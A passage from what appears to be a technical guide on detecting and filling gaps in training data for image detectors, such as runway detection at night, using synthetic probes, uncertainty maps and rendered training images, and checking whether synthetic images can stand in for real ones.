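| Night, clear, wet | 0 | 12.1, 12.8, 13.0, 13.9, 15.2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Without a correction, coverage is 0% in all three cells, even the control cell, which has 100 real images of the same conditions as its probes. A developer needs the control probes to see that 0% coverage at dusk and night doesn't show that those conditions are missing. Doubling the radius is enough to cover all the control probes, but it covers only 60% of the dusk probes and none of the night probes, so night is the clearer gap.

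To correct a probe's distance for style, the developer should subtract the square of the control distance from the square of the probe's distance, then take the square root. This works because two unrelated differences are usually almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. If style accounts for 6 units and darkness for 8, the total distance is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and subtracting 6 directly would leave only 4 of the 8 units. The corrected distance is √(13.0² − 6.6²), or about 11.2, for the middle night probe and about 4.2 for the middle dusk probe. The original radius was 4, so both are gaps, though dusk is only just outside the radius. With direct subtraction, night would still be a gap but dusk would not.

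Both corrections assume that style has the same effect in every cell. But the simulator may draw sunny runways well and runway lights badly, and the control cells can't reveal this because they are all in daytime. Using a second simulator can help. If night probes from both simulators are equally far from the training images, a fault in one simulator is a less likely explanation for the distance, though both might draw the lights badly.

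Control cells guard against false alarms. To test whether the method misses real gaps, the developer can remove all 800 hazy images from a copy of the training set and repeat the measurement. If coverage of the hazy probes doesn't fall clearly, the features hardly respond to haze, and a good score for haze is little evidence that the training set covers it. This check takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new detector.

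### Trying completeness measures on aviation data

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes some practical experience with methods of this type. It is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data is complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 references. They then tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, on larger familiar ones, and finally on aviation tasks, including finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft.

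The methods included measures of how evenly data is spread, maps of feature space, commercial tools, and *neuron coverage*, which checks how much of a network the images activate. The team dismissed few of them and found the results encouraging overall, although speech recordings converted into feature vectors gave no helpful results. But no method was sufficient on its own, none could isolate even a few of the factors that affect completeness, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully. This is partly because hardly any tools measure completeness directly, so the team had to adapt methods designed for other purposes.

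The team also noted a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can measure completeness objectively without knowing everything the data should contain. Probes only partly solve this, because they provide a reference set only for the conditions on the developer's list. The project recommends using both the ODD, to decide what data to collect, and the trained model's behaviour, to find where the data needs adjusting. The other probe test examines the model's behaviour.

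### Mapping errors and uncertainty

In the second test, the developer runs the trained detector on every probe and records how often it misses the runway in each cell. It also helps to measure the detector's uncertainty, because an error rate alone doesn't show why the detector fails. A common method is to train five detectors on the same images, starting from different random weights. The five should mostly agree where the training images make the correct answer clear, and are more likely to disagree where the training set has no similar images.

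With 30 probes per cell, part of the resulting map might look like this. The numbers are again invented, and "near" refers to the doubled radius.

| Cell, 2 to 3 km away | Training images | Probes near one | Runways missed | Detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear, wet | 100 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Day, haze, wet | 100 | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| Dusk, clear, wet | 0 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Night, clear, wet | 0 | 0 | 19 | 16 |
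| Day, snow, snow-covered | 0 | 28 | 2 | 1 |

Night looks like a data gap on all four measures. The training set has no dusk images either, but the detector still finds nearly all the runways at dusk, probably because the daytime images are similar enough. If money for new flights is limited, night flights should come first.

The hazy cell has plenty of training images, yet the detector misses more than a third of the runways there. The five detectors mostly agree, which suggests that they fail on the same probes. Runways may be hard to detect in haze, or the simulator may make the haze too thick.

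The result in the last row is suspiciously good. The training set contains no snow, so snowy probes shouldn't lie close to training images. The simulator may have failed to apply the snow setting and rendered an ordinary runway. Such a fault would hide a real gap rather than create a false one, so developers should also look at probes from empty cells that pass easily.

Some cells will look bad by chance. If the detector missed 3% of runways in every cell, it would still miss four or more out of 30 in one or two of the 120 cells. The developer should make fresh probes for any cell that looks bad before spending money on it. The developer should also treat agreement between detectors with care, because all five learned from the same images and can make the same mistake.

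### Separating data gaps from other causes

A high error rate in a cell can have at least three causes: too few training images, a condition that is hard for any detector, or faulty probes. Each needs a different response, so several checks are worth running to tell them apart.

| Check | Data gap | Hard condition | Rendering fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the detector on real images of the condition, if there are any | It fails | It fails | It succeeds |
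| Have a person look at the probes | The runway is easy to see | The runway is barely visible | Something looks wrong or is missing |
| Repeat with a second simulator | Same failure | Same failure | The result changes |
| Add training images of the condition | Errors fall on real images | Errors hardly fall | Errors fall only on that simulator's images |

Real images can largely show why the detector misses runways in the hazy cell. If it finds nearly every runway in real hazy test images, the problem is with the synthetic probes. If it misses a third of those runways too, the developer can train it with 25, 50 and 100 images per hazy cell and compare the error rates. If the error rate is still falling at 100 images, more will probably help. If it has been flat since 25, the condition is hard, and the developer may need a better camera, a different network or a narrower ODD.

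There are no real night images, so the answer depends more on the person and the second simulator and remains provisional. Night images may also be missing from the training data while the synthetic ones are badly drawn, in which case correcting the drawing would remove only some of the errors.

In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, an early example of this approach, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested a prototype that uses a camera on a small plane to detect other aircraft. They first defined its operating conditions as daylight, altitudes of 200 to 2,000 m, up to three flying objects of six types, six kinds of sky and three kinds of ground. They also defined manoeuvres, such as meeting another aircraft head-on or following it. A program spread the test cases evenly over the remaining parameters, and a logic solver rejected those that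 broke the rules.

One test contained no aircraft, so every detection was a false alarm. Most false alarms appeared over cities. The researchers thought that detailed backgrounds might confuse the detector, or that the rendered ground might be harder for it than real ground, because in real images the air softens distant ground and the camera may not focus on it. Adding simulated atmospheric effects reduced the number of false alarms, which showed that a large part of the problem was in the rendering, and the researchers kept the effects in later tests. But the detector also raised false alarms around houses in real footage, so it had a real weakness as well.

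The probes also helped the team search the real data. The detector often missed slow objects in the synthetic tests, so the team looked for one in their recordings and found a hovering drone that the system had trouble with. The few hundred frames that showed it were unlabelled and would have been hard to find among gigabytes of video.

Murschitz and colleagues say they verified eight of their nine observations, which slightly overstates their evidence. Real footage supported four of the eight, though for one of these, false alarms at the edges of mountains, they used footage of houses instead. They explained another three by how the algorithm works. For example, it never detected a flock of geese because it filters out small objects as noise. They did not check the eighth, the effect of the simulated atmosphere, against real footage. The detector worked by separating moving objects from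 the background, so its failures reflect its design and not missing training images. The study therefore supports using probes to find hard conditions and rendering faults, but it doesn't test whether probes find data gaps.

### A loop from requirements to retraining

In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) at Bosch and the University of Kassel tried to combine these steps into one process for driving systems. They start from safety requirements and link the process to ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that occur even when a system works as designed.

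A training set can have three kinds of gaps. A condition, such as dusk, may be missing or rare. The classes within a condition may be unbalanced, for instance if every dusk image contains a runway, so the detector never learns what dusk looks like without one. Or the images within a condition may lack variety, for instance if all the dusk images show the same airport. Counting the images for each condition detects the first kind. Detecting the second also requires counting the labels, and detecting the third requires examining the images themselves, for example by comparing them in feature space.

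The developer then creates synthetic test images for combinations of conditions, and covers larger combinations only where they are critical for safety. A model passes in condition o if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is its performance, τ is the required level, and α is the accepted risk of being wrong. Suppose the requirement is a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, and the developer initially considers every detection rate equally likely. If the detector finds the runway in all 30 probes for a cell, the probability that it meets the requirement is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. The cell fails the test even though there were no misses, because 30 probes are too few. The hazy cell, with 11 misses in 30, fails for a different reason, because the detector is almost certainly not good enough.

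Moustafa and colleagues call the first case a data gap and the second a confirmed performance gap. They separate them by splitting the total uncertainty about performance into two parts:

S(s) = I(s, Ψ) + S(s | Ψ),

where Ψ stands for the parameters of the distribution that describes the model's performance. The first part is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce. The second is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity and remains however much data there is.

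This split doesn't quite identify gaps in the training set, because its first part measures how little the developer knows about the model's performance. More test images will reduce that part even if the training set stays the same. If a detector has found 8 of 10 runways, the first part is about 0.06 bits. If it has found 800 of 1,000, the first part is below 0.001 bits, but the detector still misses one runway in five, and the cause may well be a lack of training images. Disagreement between separately trained detectors is a more direct sign of a training gap.

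The paper's formula for overall risk multiplies the risk in each condition by how often the condition occurs. Even complete failure in a rare condition barely changes the total, so rare conditions need separate tests. The formula contradicts the paper's suggestion that even small errors in rare conditions can greatly raise the overall risk.

After finding a gap, the developer generates synthetic training images for it, mixes them with the real ones, retrains the model and tests it again. The results may also lead to changes in the requirements. To choose the new images, Moustafa and colleagues want to extend *active learning*, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples to add. Uncertainty doesn't reflect which conditions are dangerous, so they would also use the safety requirements. They present this as a concept and report no experiment, so there is no measured evidence yet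 that this process finds more gaps or produces a better model.

### Searching without a list of conditions

All the methods so far require someone to list the conditions. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a program that instead learns from the images what can vary. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses each image into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into an image. The space of these lists is the *latent space*. Training encourages each number to follow a standard normal distribution, so the program can choose new lists and turn them into new images.

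One of the datasets, TaxiNet, contains small runway images for a system that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on the ground. The autoencoder describes each image with eight numbers. CIT4DNN divides the range of each number into 20 intervals of equal probability and treats the intervals like the values of a parameter. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight numbers and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, so there are up to 448,000 triples of intervals. A covering array of about 13,500 images contains all the triples that can occur within the central 99% of the distribution.

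The program can also look for rare images. If several of the eight numbers are unusual at once, the list lies far from the centre of the latent space. Dola and colleagues compared the central region with an outer shell that contains about 0.01% of the distribution. They counted a fault whenever two networks trained on the same data gave clearly different answers, such as headings in opposite directions.

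| Dataset | Images with a fault, central region | Images with a fault, outer shell |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5% | 20% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24% | 27% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 19% | 25% |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 13% | 17% |
| Driving scenes (Udacity) | 6% | 6% |

Rare images revealed more faults in four of the five datasets, and CIT4DNN produces them efficiently. For TaxiNet, it covered every triple in the outer shell with about 15,400 images in 64 seconds, while random sampling generated 1.7 billion images in an hour and covered only 85%. But this definition of a fault excludes any image on which both networks make the same mistake. Some of the extra faults may come from poor images, since Dola and colleagues expect images too far from the centre to stop resembling the training data.

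Full coverage of a latent space means less when the generator reproduces the dataset poorly. Dola and colleagues checked their autoencoders with the coverage formula of Naeem and colleagues, using the datasets' test images as the reference set. The best score was 0.90 for the runway images but only 0.27 for the driving scenes. So although CIT4DNN covered all the triples in the latent space for the driving scenes, the images generated from that space came close to only about a quarter of the test images.

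The bigger limitation for finding gaps in an ODD is circularity, as with an ODD derived from recorded data. The autoencoder learns only from existing images, so the program can report full coverage for an archive that contains no night landings. CIT4DNN can find unusual combinations of things already in the data, such as a strange camera angle in poor light. But its eight numbers have no names, so a person has to look at the faulty images and work out what they have in common before anyone can collect more. The method complements probes well, because it may reveal a parameter the developer forgot, while probes can show conditions the archive has never contained.

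## Filling gaps with synthetic images and testing the result on real ones

When probes indicate a gap, the developer can add synthetic training images for that condition. Testing whether the detector then works there requires real images of the condition, but a gap usually exists because there are few or none. Researchers get around this by creating an artificial gap. They choose a condition for which they have real images, replace those images with synthetic ones in the training set, and test the detector on the real ones.

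### People seen from above 70 m

Rüter and colleagues did this with altitude, for a drone that has to detect people on the ground. Their real images come from PeopleOnGrass, a public set of 2,900 drone images. They divided the 1,924 images from below 70 m into 1,154 for training, 385 for validation and 385 for testing. They withheld 588 images from above 70 m, in which the camera pointed almost straight down.

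The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on the 1,154 real images plus one of the three classes of synthetic images: shrunken photographs, people pasted onto new backgrounds, or rendered scenes. They added between 115 and 1,731 synthetic images, or 0.1 to 1.5 times the number of real ones. They trained the detector three times for each combination and averaged the scores.

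The score is average precision (AP), which is the same as mAP when a detector looks for only one kind of object. Here, a detection counts as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the label is at least half of their combined area. On the real images from above 70 m, the detector trained only on real images scored 0.27. The others scored as follows:

| Synthetic images per real image | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
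|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken photographs | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Pasted people | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Adding 115 shrunken photographs produced about 70% of the largest gain. Adding ten times as many made no further difference, and the score rose again only at the highest share. Rüter and colleagues see a trend towards better results with more images, but that trend depends on a single column of results. The pasted people and rendered scenes hardly changed the score, and adding more of them tended to lower it slightly.

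The researchers also checked whether the detector had become worse at the heights it already handled. On the 385 test images from below 70 m, it scored 0.56 without synthetic images, 0.56 to 0.58 with shrunken photographs, and 0.53 to 0.57 with the other two classes. They don't say whether any of the shrunken photographs came from these 385 images. If any did, the detector was trained on small copies of its test images, which made the check too easy.

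A score of 0.44 is a large improvement on 0.27, but it is still well below the score for lower heights and doesn't mean the detector works above 70 m. Rüter and colleagues say performance has to improve before anyone could use such a detector on a real aircraft.

### Why the order changed on a second dataset

The researchers suspected that the shrunken photographs did well because they closely resembled the test images, so they ran a second test with 60 images from Heridal, a set of aerial photographs of people in forests, parks and snow. They chose images in which people appear about as large as they do from heights above 70 m. This time, they trained three of the detectors on synthetic images alone.

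| Training images | AP on Heridal |
|---|---|
| Real images from below 70 m | 0.05 |
| Shrunken photographs | 0.15 |
| Pasted people | 0.30 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.26 |

PeopleOnGrass shows a single grassy park. The shrunken photographs show the same park, so a detector trained on them could learn what the park's ground looks like and where people tend to stand. That would help it find people in other pictures of the park but not in pictures of a forest. The pasted people appear in many landscapes, so a detector trained on them is more likely to learn what a person looks like.

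*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a pallet detector. Half-realistic synthetic images mainly improved results on the familiar test set, while randomly composed ones mainly improved results on images from outside it.

The explanation is plausible, but the Heridal test doesn't separate it from other possible causes. Some of the backgrounds for the pasted people came from Heridal itself, so the detector tested on Heridal had already seen similar ground. The researchers also changed both the test images and whether the training data included real images. They don't report how the detectors trained on real and synthetic images performed on Heridal, or how those trained only on synthetic images performed on the park images.

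### What the altitude experiment can support

The gain from shrunken photographs is unlikely to be chance. At all five shares, the average of three runs was at least 0.11 higher than for the detector without synthetic images. For the other two classes, the largest difference was 0.03, and Rüter and colleagues don't report how much the individual runs varied.

*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) gives some idea of how large that variation can be. It repeated its training with four different random starting points. For the detector trained only on real images, the uncertainty range for the average score was 0.665 to 0.722, which is wide enough to hide a difference of 0.03.

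Repeating the training doesn't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same images. If AP were a simple detection rate, 60 independent images would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around a score of 0.30. Pasted people and rendered scenes therefore gave roughly equal results on Heridal.

The choice of altitude also favours shrunken photographs, because shrinking imitates height well and the researchers could take the right sizes from the withheld images. A developer filling a gap at dusk could not imitate the missing condition by shrinking photographs, and would have no withheld images to measure.

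The poor result for rendered scenes is specific to one detector and one set of scenes. In the doctoral thesis *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, Rüter (2026) later tested more than 1,700 variations of models trained on synthetic images and found that their performance on real images varied greatly. The backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, had a strong influence, and random colour changes during training helped significantly. Developers who get no benefit from rendered images should therefore try another backbone and stronger colour changes before giving up on rendering.

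### Runways at night

Chigot and colleagues studied a gap that shrinking can't fill. They had 1,000 real daytime photographs of 19 airports and used X-Plane 12 to render 10,000 images of 199 airports, including those 19. The rendered images were all daytime in one version and half night in the other. They tested on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports that appeared in neither the real nor the rendered training images.

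They combined the real and rendered images in three ways. The first was to mix them at random. The second was to use equal numbers of both in every training step. The third added a penalty to equal numbers, which grew when the detector's internal features for real and rendered runways differed:

total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss.

The scores below run from 0 to 100. Each is an average over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. This is stricter than the scoring in the altitude experiment, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

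| Training images | Day test, rendered images all by day | Day test, half at night | Night test, half at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Rendered only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, equal numbers and penalty | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Adding rendered images nearly tripled the night score and also raised the daytime score. The real photographs helped mainly in daytime, the condition they showed. When the rendered set included night images, adding the real photographs raised the daytime score by about nine points but the night score by only 0.2.

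The penalty produced the best score at night, but it beat random mixing by only 0.4 points. The paper reports no repeated runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

More importantly, Chigot and colleagues give no night score for the detectors whose rendered training images all showed daytime. The 28-point improvement at night could therefore come partly from the 180 extra airports or the more accurate labels. Rendered daytime images raised the daytime score by at most 6.7 points, so the night images probably explain most of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

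### Which conditions to fill first

Lindén and colleagues, from Saab and Mälardalen University, used records of real flights to decide which images to render. Airliners regularly broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B. The researchers collected these broadcasts for landings at Lisbon in January 2021 and kept those from aircraft that were within 16.6 km of the runway, lined up with it and descending.

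They then chose 8,000 camera positions in each of four ways. Two methods drew positions from normal distributions fitted to the recorded heights and sideways offsets at each distance. A third moved recorded positions randomly within a 40 m box, and the fourth, for comparison, used recorded positions unchanged. The normal distributions left out some late turns onto the approach and produced mirror-image approaches that no aircraft had flown. But the four resulting detectors performed about equally well on rendered images of later flights.

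The researchers then tested two of these detectors on rendered images, changing one condition at a time. They varied the time of day from 06:30 to 19:00, roll within ±7°, yaw within ±20°, pitch from 0° to 10°, the clouds, and the airport. Performance dropped dramatically at Paris-Orly, and at Hamad International Airport in Doha the score fell to a fraction of its Lisbon level. The other changes had much smaller effects, so the researchers concluded that airport location matters most.

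This ranking applies only to the ranges the researchers tested. Both detectors had trained on a single airport, so a new airport was bound to be difficult. The tests also included no night, fog or rain. The researchers had planned to include rain, but X-Plane didn't render it correctly. In the night experiment, the detector trained on real daytime photographs scored 43 points lower at night than by day at the same eight airports, so light can matter a great deal when the range includes night.

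Lindén and colleagues also tested on real images, from ten landings at Stockholm Skavsta Airport. They trained a detector on rendered images and then on seven of the landings, used two more for validation, and tested it on the last. They repeated this ten times, dividing the landings differently each time. The average score was 79.47, compared with 78.53 without rendered images, and the difference was not statistically significant. The runway result therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that synthetic data always improves performance, although the gains in two similar experiments with road scenes were significant.

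The test on real images couldn't confirm the finding about location because the detector's training data already included the same runway. Lindén and colleagues expected a larger benefit at unfamiliar airports. Chigot and colleagues' daytime results fit that expectation, showing a gain of 6.7 points at eight airports that weren't in the detector's training data.

### Comparing synthetic filler with real images

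A detector trained with filler should be compared with one trained on real images from the gap, but neither the altitude experiment nor the night experiment includes one. The difference in score between a covered condition and the gap is a less suitable reference because it can also reflect how hard the gap is. The altitude detector scored 0.56 below 70 m and 0.27 above it, and shrunken photographs recovered 0.17 of that 0.29 difference. But people seen from higher up are also harder to detect, and more training images may not change that.

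In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) provide this reference for two other tasks. They trained one model on real daytime images and another on real day and night images, then tested both on real night images.

One task was to decide whether a wildlife camera's picture contained an animal. The model trained only on daytime images almost completely failed at night, scoring about 0.07 out of 1, while the model also trained on night images scored 0.445. Most of these cameras switch to infrared at night, so their pictures change from colour to grey.

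The other task was to detect objects in driving scenes:

| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Real day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 |

The model trained on daytime images scored 0.172 lower at night than by day. Training with real night images recovered 0.057 of this, about a third. Expecting synthetic images to close the whole gap would hold them to a standard that real images didn't meet.

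In the runway experiment, the detector trained on a random mix of images was still about 23 points worse at night than by day. Without the reference, nobody can tell how much of this difference comes from the domain gap and how much from the difficulty of seeing runways at night.

### Choosing the synthetic share

Adding synthetic images and replacing real ones are different experiments. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) replaced real images with synthetic ones while keeping the total at 2,240. Accuracy barely changed with up to 25% synthetic images and stayed at or above 99.17% with 50% to 75%, but the domain gap became pronounced at 100%. This shows how many real images a developer might be able to do without, but not whether synthetic images can fill a coverage gap.

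The share of synthetic images that works for one task may not work for another. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tried 30 ratios of synthetic to real images. The error was lowest with 7 synthetic images for every real one and stayed nearly as low up to 18, but beyond about 22 it was higher than with real images alone. In the waste detection study, adding 25% synthetic images to 86 real photographs lowered the average score from 0.691 to 0.633.

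How often a detector trains on each image also depends on how real and rendered images are mixed, not only on how many there are. Chigot and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with eight images per step, or 80,000 views. With random mixing, training used each image about seven times. With four real and four rendered images in every step, it used each real image 40 times but each rendered image only four times. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) controls this frequency separately from the number of images, and a developer should report both the frequency and the number.

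In the runway example with 120 admissible cells, the developer has 1,600 real training images in 16 cells. Putting 100 rendered images in each of the other 104 cells would take 10,400 rendered images, or 6.5 for every real one. Rendering some clear daytime images as well would be sensible. Otherwise, every rendered image would show a condition missing from the photographs, and the detector might learn a separate way of recognising rendered runways that doesn't help with real ones.

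Several shares of synthetic images are worth trying, with several training runs for each. The waste detection study used four runs for only one of its shares and warns against reading much into the shape of the curve across the others. The developer should also use different real images to choose the share than to compute the final score. Suppose five shares are equally good, but chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five will then look about 0.023 better than it is, on average. The 0.44 in the altitude experiment was the best of five scores on the same test images, so it may be slightly too high.

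### Running a withheld-gap test

The runway developer has no real night images but can practice the method on haze. The first step is to remove all 800 hazy photographs from training and divide them by airport into three parts, one for choosing the share, one for the final test, and one for training a reference detector. The training airports should not appear in the other two parts.

The developer then renders haze without using the withheld photographs to adjust its density or colour, because a real gap would have no such photographs. After choosing a share, the developer trains four detectors. The scores here are invented.

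| Training images | Real haze | Real clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Real clear | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Real clear and rendered clear | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Real clear and rendered haze | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Real clear and real haze | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Adding real hazy images raises the score by 0.30, and adding rendered hazy images raises it by 0.18, or 60% as much. Rendered images of clear weather raise it by 0.05 because they add more runways, so the haze itself contributes the other 0.13. For a fair comparison, the two rendered sets should be the same size and show the same airports from the same positions.

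The studies above each leave out part of this comparison. Rüter and colleagues include the equivalents of the first and third rows. Chigot and colleagues do too, and they also trained detectors for the second row but didn't report their scores at night. Hashemi and colleagues include the first and last rows.

Another useful control is to compare realistic synthetic images with crudely edited ones. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) used generative models to add camouflage to training photographs of military vehicles, then tested the detector on photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. Its score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Covering parts of the vehicles with plain black bars helped less, which suggests that the detector learned something about camouflage and not only how to detect partly hidden vehicles.

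The last column of the table is for checking that performance elsewhere has not fallen. An overall average can hide a fall. If the detection rate dropped by 30 percentage points in one of the 16 cells with real images and rose by two points in each of the other 15, the average would stay the same. The developer should therefore compare the cells one by one, with enough test images in each to detect a fall that matters. As in the loop proposed by Moustafa and colleagues, the results then show whether another round is needed.

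A successful rehearsal with haze supports the general method, but it doesn't show that the simulator draws runway lights well. The developer still needs some real night approaches to test the night cells. Testing takes far fewer flights than collecting a training set. The eight airports in the runway experiment were enough to reveal a 28-point improvement, but they would not be enough to show that a detector meets a strict requirement in every night cell.

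If no real night images are available, the developer can only test on synthetic ones. Hashemi and colleagues tried this by converting daytime test images to night. Tests on the converted images correctly favoured the model trained on real night images, for both wildlife and driving. However, the conversion program was also trained on real night images, so a developer who has none couldn't repeat the method in this form.

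## Checking that a synthetic image can stand for a real one

A developer without real night images has to use synthetic ones to test how well the detector works at night. The purpose of those tests determines what they can show about real flights.

Synthetic images have to meet the lowest standard when they are used for training, because the developer can judge them by how well the resulting detector performs. For example, the people that Rüter and colleagues pasted onto photographs looked unnatural but were still useful for training. The standard is higher for ranking conditions by difficulty, because the conditions that make real images harder for the detector must also make synthetic images harder. It is highest for estimating a failure rate, because the rate measured on synthetic images has to match the rate on real ones.

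Suppose a detector misses 2% of real runways in clear weather, 4% in haze, 8% in rain and 12% in snow, and its miss rate on synthetic runways is half as high in each condition. The four conditions rank in the same order on synthetic images as on real ones. But if the miss rate must be below 5%, the detector passes in rain on synthetic images, with 4%, and fails on real ones, with 8%.

### What the domain gap consists of

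The domain gap has at least four parts, and each can distort a test in its own way.

*Appearance* is the colour, texture and lighting of things in the scene. Murschitz and colleagues found that rendered ground without atmospheric effects caused many of their detector's false alarms over cities.

*Scene content* is what the scene contains and how varied it is. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) measured its influence by training networks to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or person. He trained them on two synthetic datasets, SynPeDS and VALERIE, and tested them on real images from Cityscapes. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the classes. The score for people rose with the number of different virtual pedestrians, and the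 network trained on all of VALERIE scored within 1% of one trained on Cityscapes for this class. Later parts of the datasets also added images, so the pedestrians may not explain the whole rise. But the number of images can't be the main explanation, because VALERIE gave better overall results than SynPeDS with far fewer images. For all classes together, neither dataset matched the 82.34% achieved by training on real images.

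*Sensor effects* come from the camera. Hagn added blur, colour fringes and random noise to rendered images, turned roughly the top 2% of the brightness range white, and lightened the dark areas where pedestrians tend to be. After he tuned these settings to Cityscapes, mIoU on the real images was around 7% higher.

*Labels* can differ even when the pictures match. Suppose a runway is 13 pixels wide, and the person labelling the photograph draws the box one pixel too wide on each side. A perfect detection then overlaps the label by 13/15, or 87%. If the score is an average over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, the detection fails the two strictest. The same detection on a rendered image with an exact label passes all ten, so the detector seems to do better on synthetic images although it did equally well on both.

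To tune his camera settings, Hagn measured the gap between real and synthetic data. He scored two networks, one trained on real data and one on synthetic data, on every real validation image. He then compared the histograms of their scores using the *earth mover's distance*, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other. Unlike a difference in averages, this distance shows when a network does well on most images but very badly on a few.

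Hagn also trained six networks on Cityscapes from different random starting weights and got nearly identical histograms, which shows that the starting weights have little effect. He concluded that only the training data determines the histogram's shape, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of architecture because all six networks had the same one.

All his measurements are of networks trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones. To check whether a synthetic *test* is valid, a developer has to keep the model fixed and change the test images.

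### Rebuilding real scenes

The most direct method is a paired test. The developer takes real images with known position, attitude, time and weather, renders the same views, and runs the same detector on both versions. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

| | Found in the synthetic image | Missed in the synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real image | 180 | 6 |
| Missed in the real image | 8 | 6 |

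The detector gives the same result on 186 of the 200 pairs, or 93%, and its miss rate is 7% on real images and 6% on synthetic ones. But only 6 of the 14 real misses also occur on the synthetic images. That is well above the roughly one expected by chance, though a developer who studied only the synthetic failures would overlook the other 8.

The miss rates may also differ by more than the measured one percentage point. That difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the miss rate on real images could be nearly 5 points higher than on synthetic ones. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,700 pairs.

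*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a paired test in the opposite direction. The researchers recreated some rendered scenes of a car's interior in a real vehicle, which gave them 53 pairs. The system under test was right on both versions or wrong on both in 89% of comparisons. This average is a poor guide to any single condition, because disagreement was only 2% for features such as the driver's emotion or the presence of a phone, while the system often made mistakes in scenes with luggage in the back or with a belted driver in a black shirt.

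Each synthetic image has to match its real counterpart closely. *C-DFF* (2026), which compares what a driving model relies on in real and synthetic images, warns that misalignment makes the measured difference too large. With the camera settings used earlier, an error of 0.1° in the recorded yaw moves a runway about 1.6 pixels sideways. At 3 km, where the runway is about 13 pixels wide, this shift alone reduces the overlap between the two detected boxes to 79%.

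### The right answer for the wrong reason

A model can give the same output on a real image and its synthetic version while relying on different things in each, such as lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky of the synthetic one. Its outputs may then differ in the next scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They altered each image just enough to change the model's output by a set amount, and treated the altered pixels as a map of the evidence the model had used. They then measured how much the maps for the real and synthetic versions differed.

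The researchers used 96 real street images from the KITTI dataset and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives frame by frame. Ten image generators produced new versions of the virtual scenes. The researchers then ran three models on the results: one that chooses a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. If agreement in output meant that a model had used the same evidence, the difference between the maps would fall as agreement rose. The correlations between the two were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines, so agreement in output was almost no guide to whether a model had used the same evidence.

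A measure that was mostly noise would also give correlations near zero, so the researchers tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering model to use a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. The two copies matched the original model's output equally well. The difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and that copy's map was concentrated on the patch. So the measure can detect a large change in mechanism, at least in the steering model. A similar test for the other two models didn't work.

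The measure is much less dependable for individual images. When Safaei and colleagues computed the maps by a second method, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.87 for the drivable area but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The synthetic images also did poorly on the simpler test of comparing outputs. With the basic generator, the drivable areas the model marked in the real and synthetic versions overlapped by only 38% on average. A developer should compare outputs first and examine the evidence only where the outputs agree. The researchers suggest using a large difference in evidence to question a simulation, but not treating a small one as proof of safety.

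### Comparing error rates within cells

Many real images can't be recreated synthetically, because nobody recorded the aircraft's exact position. The developer can still compare the miss rates on real and synthetic images from the same cell if both sets contain a similar mix of distances, angles and types of airport.

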